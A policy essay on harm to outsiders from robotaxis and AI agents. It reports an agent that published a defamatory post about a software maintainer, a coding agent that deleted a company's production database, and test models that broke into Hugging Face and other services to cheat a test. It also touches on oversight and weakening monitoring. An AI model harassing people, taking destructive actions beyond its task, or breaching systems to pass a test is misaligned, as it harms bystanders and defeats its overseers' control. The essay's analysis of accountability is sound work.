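Austin's school district cited 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were going to and from school. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, then asked the company whether it had done so and whether it planned a recall. Shepardson (2025) reports in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* that Waymo announced a recall in early December and said it should recognize "when our behavior should be better". The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

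Waymo published the mechanism within about three months of the first known incident, far more than Cruise volunteered in the days after its crash. But by then regulators had begun asking, and the cars already had the new software. Parents did not have the explanation during the weeks when it would have been most useful. The comparison also makes Waymo look a little better than it should, since nobody had been hurt and it had less to lose by being open.

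The violations continued after the update, and the NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026, two months later. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

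The update may still have partly worked. The first incident that Waymo linked to the fault came only eight weeks before the update was finished, while NHTSA may have kept counting for most of a year afterwards. Even if the weekly number of violations had halved, most of them could still have come after the update. NHTSA has not published the total, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate.

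Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation does not always lead to a citation, as the first incident in Waymo's own chronology shows.

Recalls, citations and inquiries record what institutions did. They don't measure how much parents in Austin or Atlanta trust the cars, but they give those parents some evidence to judge by. Because Waymo had named a specific fault and a date by which it said the fault was fixed, NHTSA could count later incidents and question whether the fix had worked. Until that inquiry ends, a child getting off a bus has good reason not to assume that a stopped Waymo will stay stopped.

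## AI agents whose actions reached people who had not chosen them

An AI agent can harm people who don't know it exists, whereas a parent at a school bus stop can see a Waymo coming and knows which company runs it. In 2026, agents attacked a volunteer's reputation, deleted car-rental firms' booking records and broke into outside companies. None of the people harmed had asked an agent to do anything, and they differed greatly in what they could find out about the harm and what they could do about it.

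### An attack on a software volunteer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library for Python programmers, with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make the library slightly faster. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes closing the submission as routine. Matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to take part in every contribution, and the project had reserved this task to teach beginners how to contribute.

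On February 11, the agent published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. It had gone through his past contributions and searched the internet for personal information, and it presented invented details as fact. A second post, *Two Hours of War* (2026), published under the account name crabby-rathbun, listed next steps such as documenting future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". The agent then published an apology, but the attack stayed online.

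Shambaugh already knew he was dealing with an AI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out one clue, a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji in the contributor's profile. The emoji suggested OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer. Knowing that the contributor was an AI spared Shambaugh the worse fear that the rant came from an obsessive person who might want to physically hurt him. Someone who took the agent for a human could reasonably have feared that.

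It did not help Shambaugh stop the agent. He could refuse its code, but he could not take down its post or switch it off, and no company ran it. According to Shambaugh, OpenClaw was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and people could set up an agent without identifying themselves. He publicly asked the agent's owner to contact him, and spent hours that day writing his own account to counter the agent's.

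The operator came forward anonymously about six days later, having left the agent running in the meantime. In a statement quoted by Shambaugh, the operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had supervised the agent mostly through very short messages, such as "respond how you want", and wrote of the attack, "I do not know why". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize".

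Operators are often best placed to explain what an agent did, but this one had barely watched the agent. The operator did publish the agent's personality file, a page of plain English that the agent read at the start of each session. One line was "Don't stand down". The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when that line had been added or changed. The operator had also switched the agent between models from several companies, so no single company could have reconstructed everything it did.

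Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. Shambaugh's analysis of the account's public activity showed that it worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack came eight hours in. This pattern makes a human impostor unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against an operator having ordered the attack, because the operator could have done so in a single private message that would not appear in the public record.

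Shambaugh thought the incident showed "our systems of reputation, identity, and trust breaking down". He contrasted it with a mistake by the news site Ars Technica, which had covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. The site admitted the error, its reporter took responsibility, and readers knew whom to blame, which Shambaugh considered an example of trust working properly.

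He still thought agents had a lot of potential to improve software. He mainly distrusted agents that nobody can trace to a responsible person, which seems proportionate, given that he had just spent six days trying and failing to find such a person.

### The deleted bookings

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a problem with its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume, which the agent deleted in nine seconds, held the live database and its recent backups.

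On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old. Crane spent the day helping firms reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some recent PocketOS customers were still paying for the software, but their accounts were missing from the restored database.

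Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on April 30 that Crane and Railway both said PocketOS had recovered the missing data. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, Railway helped recover it.

The rental firms had chosen PocketOS, but nothing in Crane's account suggests that they had chosen the agent. They were in a similar position to airline passengers who chose a flight but not MCAS. The people at the counter had not even chosen PocketOS. None of them, including Crane, could have intervened in nine seconds.

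The chance to prevent the deletion had come earlier. The agent used an access token (a digital key) that it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and Crane did not know that it could also delete data. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation before deleting the volume. The firms' only protection was the copies of bookings scattered across their email and calendars.

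Crane identified an AI agent as the cause in a public post within about a day. He does not say what he told the firms or when, and a customer whose booking had vanished may have heard only that the computer was down. Crane also had an interest in where the blame fell, since he blamed Cursor and Railway and had contacted lawyers. However, much of what he wrote can be checked, and some of it counts against PocketOS, such as the warning he quotes from Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

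Crane's comments on trust were about his suppliers. He urged other companies to reconsider Railway and accused Cursor of advertising safeguards that did not work. He did not report what the firms using PocketOS thought of it. A firm that read his account would at least know to ask whether PocketOS now keeps backups somewhere else, and could judge the answer without knowing anything about AI.

### Companies that models broke into during tests

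In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Stan (2026) reported in *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* that models being tested at Anthropic had also breached outside organizations.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and stopped it on its own systems, which gave it far more control than Shambaugh or the rental firms had. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent. The company had reported the incident to law enforcement but did not yet know which model was involved or who was running it. It was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data, but it advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, which they could do before anyone had an explanation.

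Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified its models as the source. It said its own security team had discovered the unusual activity but did not say when. The date matters because an earlier warning could have helped Hugging Face, which was already containing the intrusion when the two companies' security teams made contact.

OpenAI said the models had gone to extreme lengths to get the answers to a test. It had left some safeguards off to measure the most the models could do. Hugging Face learned from this explanation that nobody had targeted its customers, but not why the models had treated another company's systems as a permissible way to pass.

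Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said of OpenAI, "We strongly believe there was no malicious intent on their part," as quoted in ABC7 New York's *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026). In Lee and See's terms, he had learned something about purpose, which can make trust less fragile. But OpenAI's good intentions are little evidence of what its models will do in the next test. Delangue was also speaking for a company that was working with OpenAI on the investigation and had just joined its program for giving defenders access to advanced models, so his statement isn't a good measure of how much he trusted OpenAI. It also isn't evidence of how much Hugging Face's users trusted OpenAI.

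Other people had even less information. On July 28, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. It did not name the services but said it would keep notifying their owners. It did not mention notifying the account holders, who may have had to rely on the services to tell them.

Fortune (2026) described significant pressure on OpenAI to explain more. By then, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, and OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its first statement. OpenAI brought in two AI safety research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behavior and publish their findings along with the terms of their engagement. Chesterman (2026) reports in *They can book trips and manage work projects* that OpenAI published its own review in August, which called the incident a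 "warning shot".

### What an agent's own account can establish

After the deletion at PocketOS, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed instead of checking, run a destructive command nobody had requested, and not read Railway's documentation. Crane called this a confession and presented it as evidence. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advised skepticism about the details, since some came from the chatbot's reports about itself.

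That caution makes sense because a language model generates text that fits the material it has, which here would have included its instructions, the record of its actions and Crane's question. A different model that had deleted nothing could probably write much the same confession if it were given the same material and asked to reply as the culprit. The confession is therefore weak evidence of anything the record does not already show.

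Some of the agent's statements can be checked against that record, such as its admission that nobody had asked for the deletion. There is no such check on others, such as its statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That statement may be true, but a model would also be likely to write it if the real cause had been something else. The list of broken rules describes the failure but doesn't explain why those rules did not prevent the deletion.

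MJ Rathbun's accounts contradicted each other. One lesson in its second post was to "fight back", but in its apology of the same date, *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (preserved by Longterm Wiki), the lesson was to ask for clarification and not to escalate. The operator switched between models, so different models may have written the attack and the apology.

In a later comment, the agent claimed that it had deployed itself, and that its operator's instruction not to waste effort on arguments came only after the incident. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and warned against relying on it, but he later cited its claim about the timing as part of his evidence that the agent had acted alone. The anonymous operator gave the same timing, but anyone trying to avoid blame would have a reason to do so.

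An experiment would be better evidence. Someone with the same models and personality file could repeatedly reject the agent's code, with and without the line "Don't stand down" in the file, and count how often the agent attacked the reviewer. Outsiders cannot easily do this because they don't know which models the operator was using or what the file contained that day.

Explaining why the PocketOS deletion succeeded doesn't require understanding the model. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, points out that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had. Why the agent attempted the deletion remains unknown, but the attempt would have failed regardless of the reason if the token had worked only for web domains.

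Hugging Face also worked from records, in its case more than 17,000 logged events. It first tried to analyze them with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, so it had to use a model running on its own computers. Shambaugh also found that chatbots often stopped partway when he asked them to research his case. He blamed the sensitivity of the subject, but two readers of his blog suggested that people had filled the agent's pages with a phrase that makes Anthropic's models refuse to continue.

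### Where the comparison with road traffic fails

A cyclist near a robotaxi often can't find out why it stopped, but can see the car and keep away from it. People affected by AI agents may be unable to see or avoid the agents.

| Person affected | Could they tell that a machine was responsible? | Could they find out who ran it? | Could they stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist behind a robotaxi | Usually, by looking at the car | Usually, from the company's markings | No, but they can keep their distance |
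| Shambaugh | Yes, because he knew the signs | Only after six days, and without a name | No, though he could refuse its code |
| Car-rental firms | Only if someone told them | They knew PocketOS, but perhaps not that it used an agent | No |
| Hugging Face | Yes, from its own analysis | Only once OpenAI was identified as the source | Yes, on its own systems |

Someone who receives a hostile message online may mistake an agent for a person or a person for an agent. Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for agents.

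Finding the owner matters because the owner can usually stop the system. California could suspend Cruise's permit, and Waymo could update every car in its fleet. But no one could recall all the copies of OpenClaw, and Shambaugh could not tell which computer one agent was running on. Some agents' owners are easier to identify. Hugging Face learned within days whose models had broken in, because a large company was running them and came forward.

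An agent's reach is also harder to limit than a car's. A car endangers a cyclist only while it is nearby. The agent was active for 59 hours, and Shambaugh was asleep or at work for much of that time. Its post could still turn up years later when an employer searches for his name. He had some protection because he had already removed personal information from data brokers' files and frozen his credit reports. Few people take such precautions against a stranger's software, and the precautions would not have helped a rental firm whose supplier lost its bookings.

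### What outsiders can infer about other agents

Researchers can compare Waymo's injury record with human drivers' because the company publishes its mileage. There are no equivalent totals for AI agents, such as the number of tasks they carry out or the number of outsiders they harm, so nobody can work out whether this kind of harm is rare or common.

The rate at which a model misbehaves in tests doesn't directly show how often it harms outsiders. Cheating on a task may affect only the person who set it, and a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. But cheating can also harm outsiders, as when an attempt to cheat on a test led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Even if an agent misbehaved in only a hypothetical 1% of its tasks, it would have about a 63% chance of misbehaving at least once in 100 independent tasks.

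Judging one agent by another is also risky, though Longoni and colleagues found that people tend to think algorithms are alike. The agent at PocketOS had explicit safety rules, while MJ Rathbun had an instruction in its personality file not to stand down. Someone harmed by one would have learned little about the other. MJ Rathbun's operator also changed models during use, so even knowing the model at one moment might not have helped for long.

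These three incidents drew attention because they were unusual, and the reactions to them don't show how much the public trusts agents that they don't use. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with MJ Rathbun, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog, and he took this as a sign that the attack had worked. But commenters are not a representative sample of the public, and some may have thought the code deserved a fair review without believing the accusations. The other statements come from two company heads, each with business interests at stake.

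Agents like MJ Rathbun spread only in 2026, so researchers have had little time to study the people they affect. Existing experiments cover parts of the problem. Kim and colleagues studied students who depended on an advisor who sometimes used AI, and Longoni and colleagues had participants read about algorithms that made decisions about other people. None of these participants had been affected in their own lives by an agent's unexplained action.

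A survey of people affected by AI agents they had not chosen could miss some of them, because they may not know an agent was involved. The Berkeley researchers could ask Bay Area residents whether they had encountered a robotaxi, but a customer who lost a car booking that Saturday might truthfully answer that, as far as they knew, they had never encountered an AI agent.

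## Rules and proposals for people affected by AI agents they do not use

A customer whose car booking vanished could not ask for an explanation or compensation without first learning that an agent was involved. Existing laws and newer proposals address parts of this problem for outsiders, the people affected by agents they neither use nor direct. The table lists five measures and what each could give an outsider if everyone complied.

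| Measure | Is it in force for AI agents? | What could an outsider gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Marking an agent's actions with its identity and owner | Only in part, in the EU | Some choice about dealing with the agent, and someone to contact |
| A channel for objecting to an agent or stopping it | Apparently not as a general duty | Some control |
| An explanation after a decision | In the EU, but probably of little use before December 2027 | An explanation |
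| Compulsory incident reports | For automated cars in the US, but not for agents | Performance feedback |
| Liability | Yes, though lawyers disagree about how far it reaches | Compensation, and indirect influence over how carefully owners use agents |

### Marking agents and naming their owners

A marking scheme could work like license plates. Every message, login or code submission from an agent would carry an identifier that can be traced to a responsible person or company. Software makers would have to build in the identifier, websites would have to check for it, and owners would have to register. A registry could keep an owner's name private and release it only after a credible complaint.

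The rules in force that come closest to covering people affected by AI agents they do not use are in Article 50 of the EU AI Act. According to the law firm Reed Smith, these rules have applied since August 2, 2026, to AI that interacts directly with people and to AI that generates content. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave content generators already on the market until December 2 to comply. The law firm Cobalt notes that the European Commission has published guidelines and that a voluntary code covers marking AI-generated content.

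Under these rules, people can learn that they are dealing with a machine, but not who runs it. Shambaugh, the software volunteer whom an agent attacked in a blog post, had already worked out that it was an AI, but he still needed to find its owner.

*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard to classify AI systems by how risky they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. They base the scheme on medieval English animal law. A city's business-advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian, because it is low-risk and has an owner who must fix its mistakes. A system that prioritizes emergency-room patients is like a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner. An open-source model that thousands of developers have copied is like a fox, which has no owner but is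 tolerable. A dangerous system outside anyone's control is like a wolf, which medieval communities set out to eliminate.

The agent that attacked Shambaugh shows a difficulty with this scheme. Nobody could find its owner for six days, so to Shambaugh it was effectively ownerless, like a wild animal. An identifier linking the agent to its owner would have fixed that without changing the agent's behavior. Weinstock describes an agent that splits a task among thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct who did what, so each subagent would also need to carry the original owner's identifier.

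People who want to hide would leave the mark off or have their agent pose as a human. Websites could turn away unmarked agents, but only those they recognized as agents. Marking would work better with ordinary, careless owners, who may be the larger group.

Marking AI agents would mainly benefit outsiders by giving them some choice, since a software project could refuse marked agents before reading the code they submit. Marks would also make performance feedback possible, because ten people with complaints could discover that they were all about the same agent. However, a mark would not stop an agent or explain its behavior.

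### A way to object or to stop an agent

Knowing who owns an agent helps the people it affects only if the owner responds to them. A stop channel would require owners to publish a contact address, keep someone available who can pause the agent, and answer objections within a set time.

Firefighters and ambulance crews have a similar problem with driverless cars. *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the US road-safety regulator found that the cars were driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. The regulator gave the companies until the end of the month to present solutions. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the Transportation Department as saying that a car that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public". Emergency crews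 have a powerful agency to speak for them, but a cyclist who wants a stalled car moved does not have the same standing, nor does someone an AI agent is writing about.

Courts can also stop an agent. In March 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity from logging into people's Amazon accounts. The users had asked it to, but Amazon had not agreed, and the court decided that the users' permission was not enough. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), the case is now before an appeals court. Amazon was an outsider in that it had not chosen the agent, but it knew whom to sue and could afford to. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, whose analysis PYMNTS summarizes, warns that platforms could use a veto over agents to limit customers' choices and protect their own advertising revenue.

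A stop button that anyone could press would invite similar abuse. Some pedestrians already step in front of robotaxis just to make them brake, and a business could file objections to halt a competitor's agent. As a compromise, an objection could pause only the agent's actions toward the person who objects, while someone reviews the rest. Under that rule, the agent would have had to take down its post about Shambaugh but could have kept submitting code elsewhere.

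How much control this gives depends on how fast the harm happens. The agent that attacked Shambaugh stayed active for 51 hours after publishing its post, long enough for an objection to matter. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. When harm happens that fast, outsiders have to rely on limits that someone set in advance, such as a confirmation step before deletion.

### Article 86: an explanation after a decision

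Article 86 of the European Union's *EU AI Act* gives a right to people whom an AI system affects, whether or not they use it. It applies when three conditions are met:

- An organization made a decision about the person on the basis of the system's output.
- The system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring and credit scoring. Article 86 leaves out the part of the list that covers critical infrastructure.
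- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The person can then ask the organization, called the deployer, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the final choice. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, contrasts this right with Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which covers only fully automated decisions.

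Suppose an employer rejects an applicant for a warehouse job. A useful explanation would be that software ranked 200 applications, found no forklift license in this one and placed it 140th, and that a recruiter interviewed the top 20. An applicant who has a license would then know what went wrong and could challenge it. The applicant could not check an explanation such as "our system identified stronger candidates".

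The right to an explanation in Article 86 formally began to apply on August 2, 2026, and the July amendments did not change it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the amendments postponed until December 2, 2027, the rules that determine which listed systems count as high-risk. It seems doubtful that anyone can enforce the right before then. Even afterwards, the Act will apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly, with a separate deadline of August 2, 2030, for those intended for public authorities. A job applicant in 2028 might therefore have a right to an explanation from one employer but not from another, depending on the age of the software. Enforcement may also be uneven, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several member states have yet to appoint the authorities that will supervise certain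 AI systems.

Article 86 would probably not have helped in any of the 2026 agent incidents. The people were harmed by an agent's own actions, and the article covers only decisions that an organization makes with a high-risk system. The right to an explanation also comes too late to offer choice or control. One explanation is little evidence of how often a system errs, and it could raise trust in a bad system, as explanations did in the soldier experiments.

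### Compulsory incident reports

Since 2021, US companies have had to report crashes involving automated cars. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules and runs for three years from April 2025. The manufacturers and operators it names must report a crash within five days if someone died or went to the hospital, if an airbag opened, if a driverless vehicle was involved and any vehicle needed towing, or if any vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. They report less serious crashes of driverless cars monthly, generally if the damage exceeds $1,000. Companies that fail to report face fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

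Two of the definitions are particularly useful to outsiders. A company must report a crash once it hears of it from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. A crash also counts if the automated car allegedly contributed to it without touching anyone. This includes crashes between other road users avoiding a stalled robotaxi, which Waymo's own safety comparison leaves out.

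But the order requires a report only if there is an impact. It doesn't require one when a cyclist stops just short of a robotaxi's bumper, or when a car drives past a school bus that has its stop arm out.

The regulator, NHTSA, publishes most of what it receives. Companies can ask it to withhold three items as business secrets: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. These items are the most likely to explain a crash, so outsiders learn more about which crashes happened than about why. NHTSA also acknowledges that companies have sometimes reported driver-assistance systems as fully automated ones, and the reverse. Nobody can calculate crash rates from the published counts without each company's mileage.

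The reports seem to lead to repairs. NHTSA calls them a primary source of information about possible defects. In May 2026 it opened an investigation into the robotaxi developer Avride after identifying 16 crashes, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles whose software could change lanes without yielding. The reports probably contributed, though the case summary does not state how the agency learned of the crashes. The usual argument against reporting duties is that they burden companies, and the 2025 version significantly eased some of them, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

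There is no equivalent list of reportable events, with deadlines and fines, for AI agents. In October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and fix any harm. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this came after Anthropic revealed that its models had given the police a false tip while the company was testing them. The group warned that it would not tolerate delays, but a warning is much weaker than such a list. Companies also publish some incidents voluntarily. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October report on unintended actions by its models in tests and internal use.

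A version of the crash order for agents would have to define what counts as a crash. The definition could cover any case in which an agent deletes an outsider's data, enters a system without permission or publishes accusations about a named person. The order should also require companies to report how many tasks their agents carry out. If two companies each report ten incidents, but one ran a million tasks and the other ten million, the first company's agents caused ten times as many incidents per task.

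Such an order would work better on companies like OpenAI than on private individuals. The road-safety regulator can name every robotaxi company, but no agency could list everyone who runs an agent on a home computer.

### Who pays when a careful owner's agent harms a stranger

Suppose a photographer uses an agent to tidy her online storage. She tests it on copies first, gives it access only to her own folder and checks its work every evening. An obscure flaw in how the agent handles shared links causes it to delete a stranger's files, and he spends $4,000 recreating them.

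Under negligence, the stranger can recover the money only by showing that someone failed to take reasonable care. The photographer took reasonable care, so the stranger bears the loss unless he can show that the agent's developer or the storage company did not. Under strict liability, he only has to show that the agent caused the harm, and whoever the rule makes responsible must pay.

The case for a negligence rule is that it rewards care without punishing people for accidents they could not reasonably have prevented. It also treats agents and people alike. For example, the agent might cause a $4,000 loss once in every 1,000 jobs, an average of $4 per job, while a careful human assistant might cause the same loss once in every 500, an average of $8. If the photographer has to pay for the agent's accidents but not the assistant's, she may switch to the assistant, which would leave strangers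 worse off.

The first argument for strict liability is that the stranger did not choose the agent, gained nothing from it and could not have protected himself. Strict liability also makes owners consider whether to use an agent at all. If each job saves the photographer $3 but costs strangers an average of $4, strict liability gives her a reason to stop using the agent, while a negligence rule gives her none as long as she is careful. Strict liability also means the stranger does not have to prove carelessness when the evidence is on someone else's computer.

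Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Strict liability seems better for them then, especially where the owner can buy insurance. The comparison with the human assistant is a serious objection, but it depends on the agent being safer than the assistant, and nobody has figures showing that agents in general are.

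US lawmakers have proposed both approaches. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for failing to reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack, a standard close to negligence. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. Neither proposal is law. The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build.

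The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, says that agents are not independent actors. Under this view, a company cannot blame its agent, but it remains unsettled whether the developer or the owner should pay, or whether reasonable care is a defense. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has similarly barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves in court by blaming the AI. The photographer could not blame her agent under that rule, but she could presumably still argue that she had been careful.

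Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether the company or person who deployed an agent authorized its conduct. In the example, the answer is unclear because the photographer authorized tidying but not deleting someone else's files. Criminal law has a similar gap, because the main US hacking law requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acts on its own. According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

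EU rules also have gaps. The EU withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses renewed calls for such rules with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, published in December 2026, Rossini (2026) still found essential gaps, especially for model developers.

Contracts between developers and owners can divide the cost of harm between them, but they do not bind people who did not sign them. No liability rule helps someone if they cannot find the agent's owner or the owner has no money. Liability gives outsiders compensation rather than choice or feedback, though a lawsuit may uncover records that serve as an explanation.

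### When developers cannot explain the model

One objection to several of these measures is that developers cannot supply what they require. If a company doesn't know why its model deleted a file, it cannot give a truthful explanation, and a court may struggle to decide whether better design would have prevented the deletion.

The objection is partly right. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding their mechanisms. Full understanding has proved difficult to reach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar change at Google DeepMind.

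Researchers can partly explain a model's behavior. Lindsey's team investigates real incidents by asking what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which features of the situation influenced it. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are proving workable, and Anthropic uses them to monitor its models, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The reasoning that many models write out before they act is an older source of explanations, but it may be becoming less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so an investigator who reads only the written reasoning could miss what led to the action.

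These methods also require access to the model's internals. Anthropic can use them on Claude. The photographer and the stranger cannot.

But assigning responsibility does not always require a full explanation of the model's behavior. A record of an agent's instructions, permissions and actions can show who gave it access, what they asked it to do and what it did. In the PocketOS incident, for example, a court could assign responsibility for the token's excessive permissions and the missing confirmation step without knowing why the model attempted the deletion. Under strict liability, proof that the agent caused the harm would be enough.

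Someone has to keep an agent's records, and its owner may have reasons to lose them. The July amendments let the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to preserve data and explain their systems. The companies give those explanations to the AI Office, so the person harmed may never see them.

The record does not show why the model took that action or whether it would do so again under slightly different instructions. If the cause lies in the model and not in one company's setup, every business that uses the model may have the same problem. A court can order compensation without answering these questions, but outsiders need some idea of the answers to decide how much to trust other agents.

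### Whether these measures improve calibration

No study appears to have tested whether any of the five measures makes outsiders' trust better match how well agents perform. The evidence that people want such measures is better. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reported in June that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. This gives lawmakers a reason to act, because people who bear a risk have a claim to be heard. But people could want accountability because they trust the cars too little or because they have judged them correctly, and the poll doesn't show which.

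The indirect evidence is strongest for incident reports. In laboratory tasks, people made better use of an algorithm when they could compare its record with their own. But those people could choose when to rely on the algorithm. Also, few outsiders will look up a crash database. They are more likely to hear about incidents from journalists and regulators, who may pass on the alarming cases and leave out the totals.

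Researchers could test this by describing two agents to people who use neither, one that harms an outsider in 1 of every 100 tasks and another that does so in 1 of every 10,000. Half of the participants would also see both agents' incident records. If the records help people tell the agents apart, those participants should trust the second agent much more than the first. If the records raise or lower their trust in both agents equally, they have not helped.
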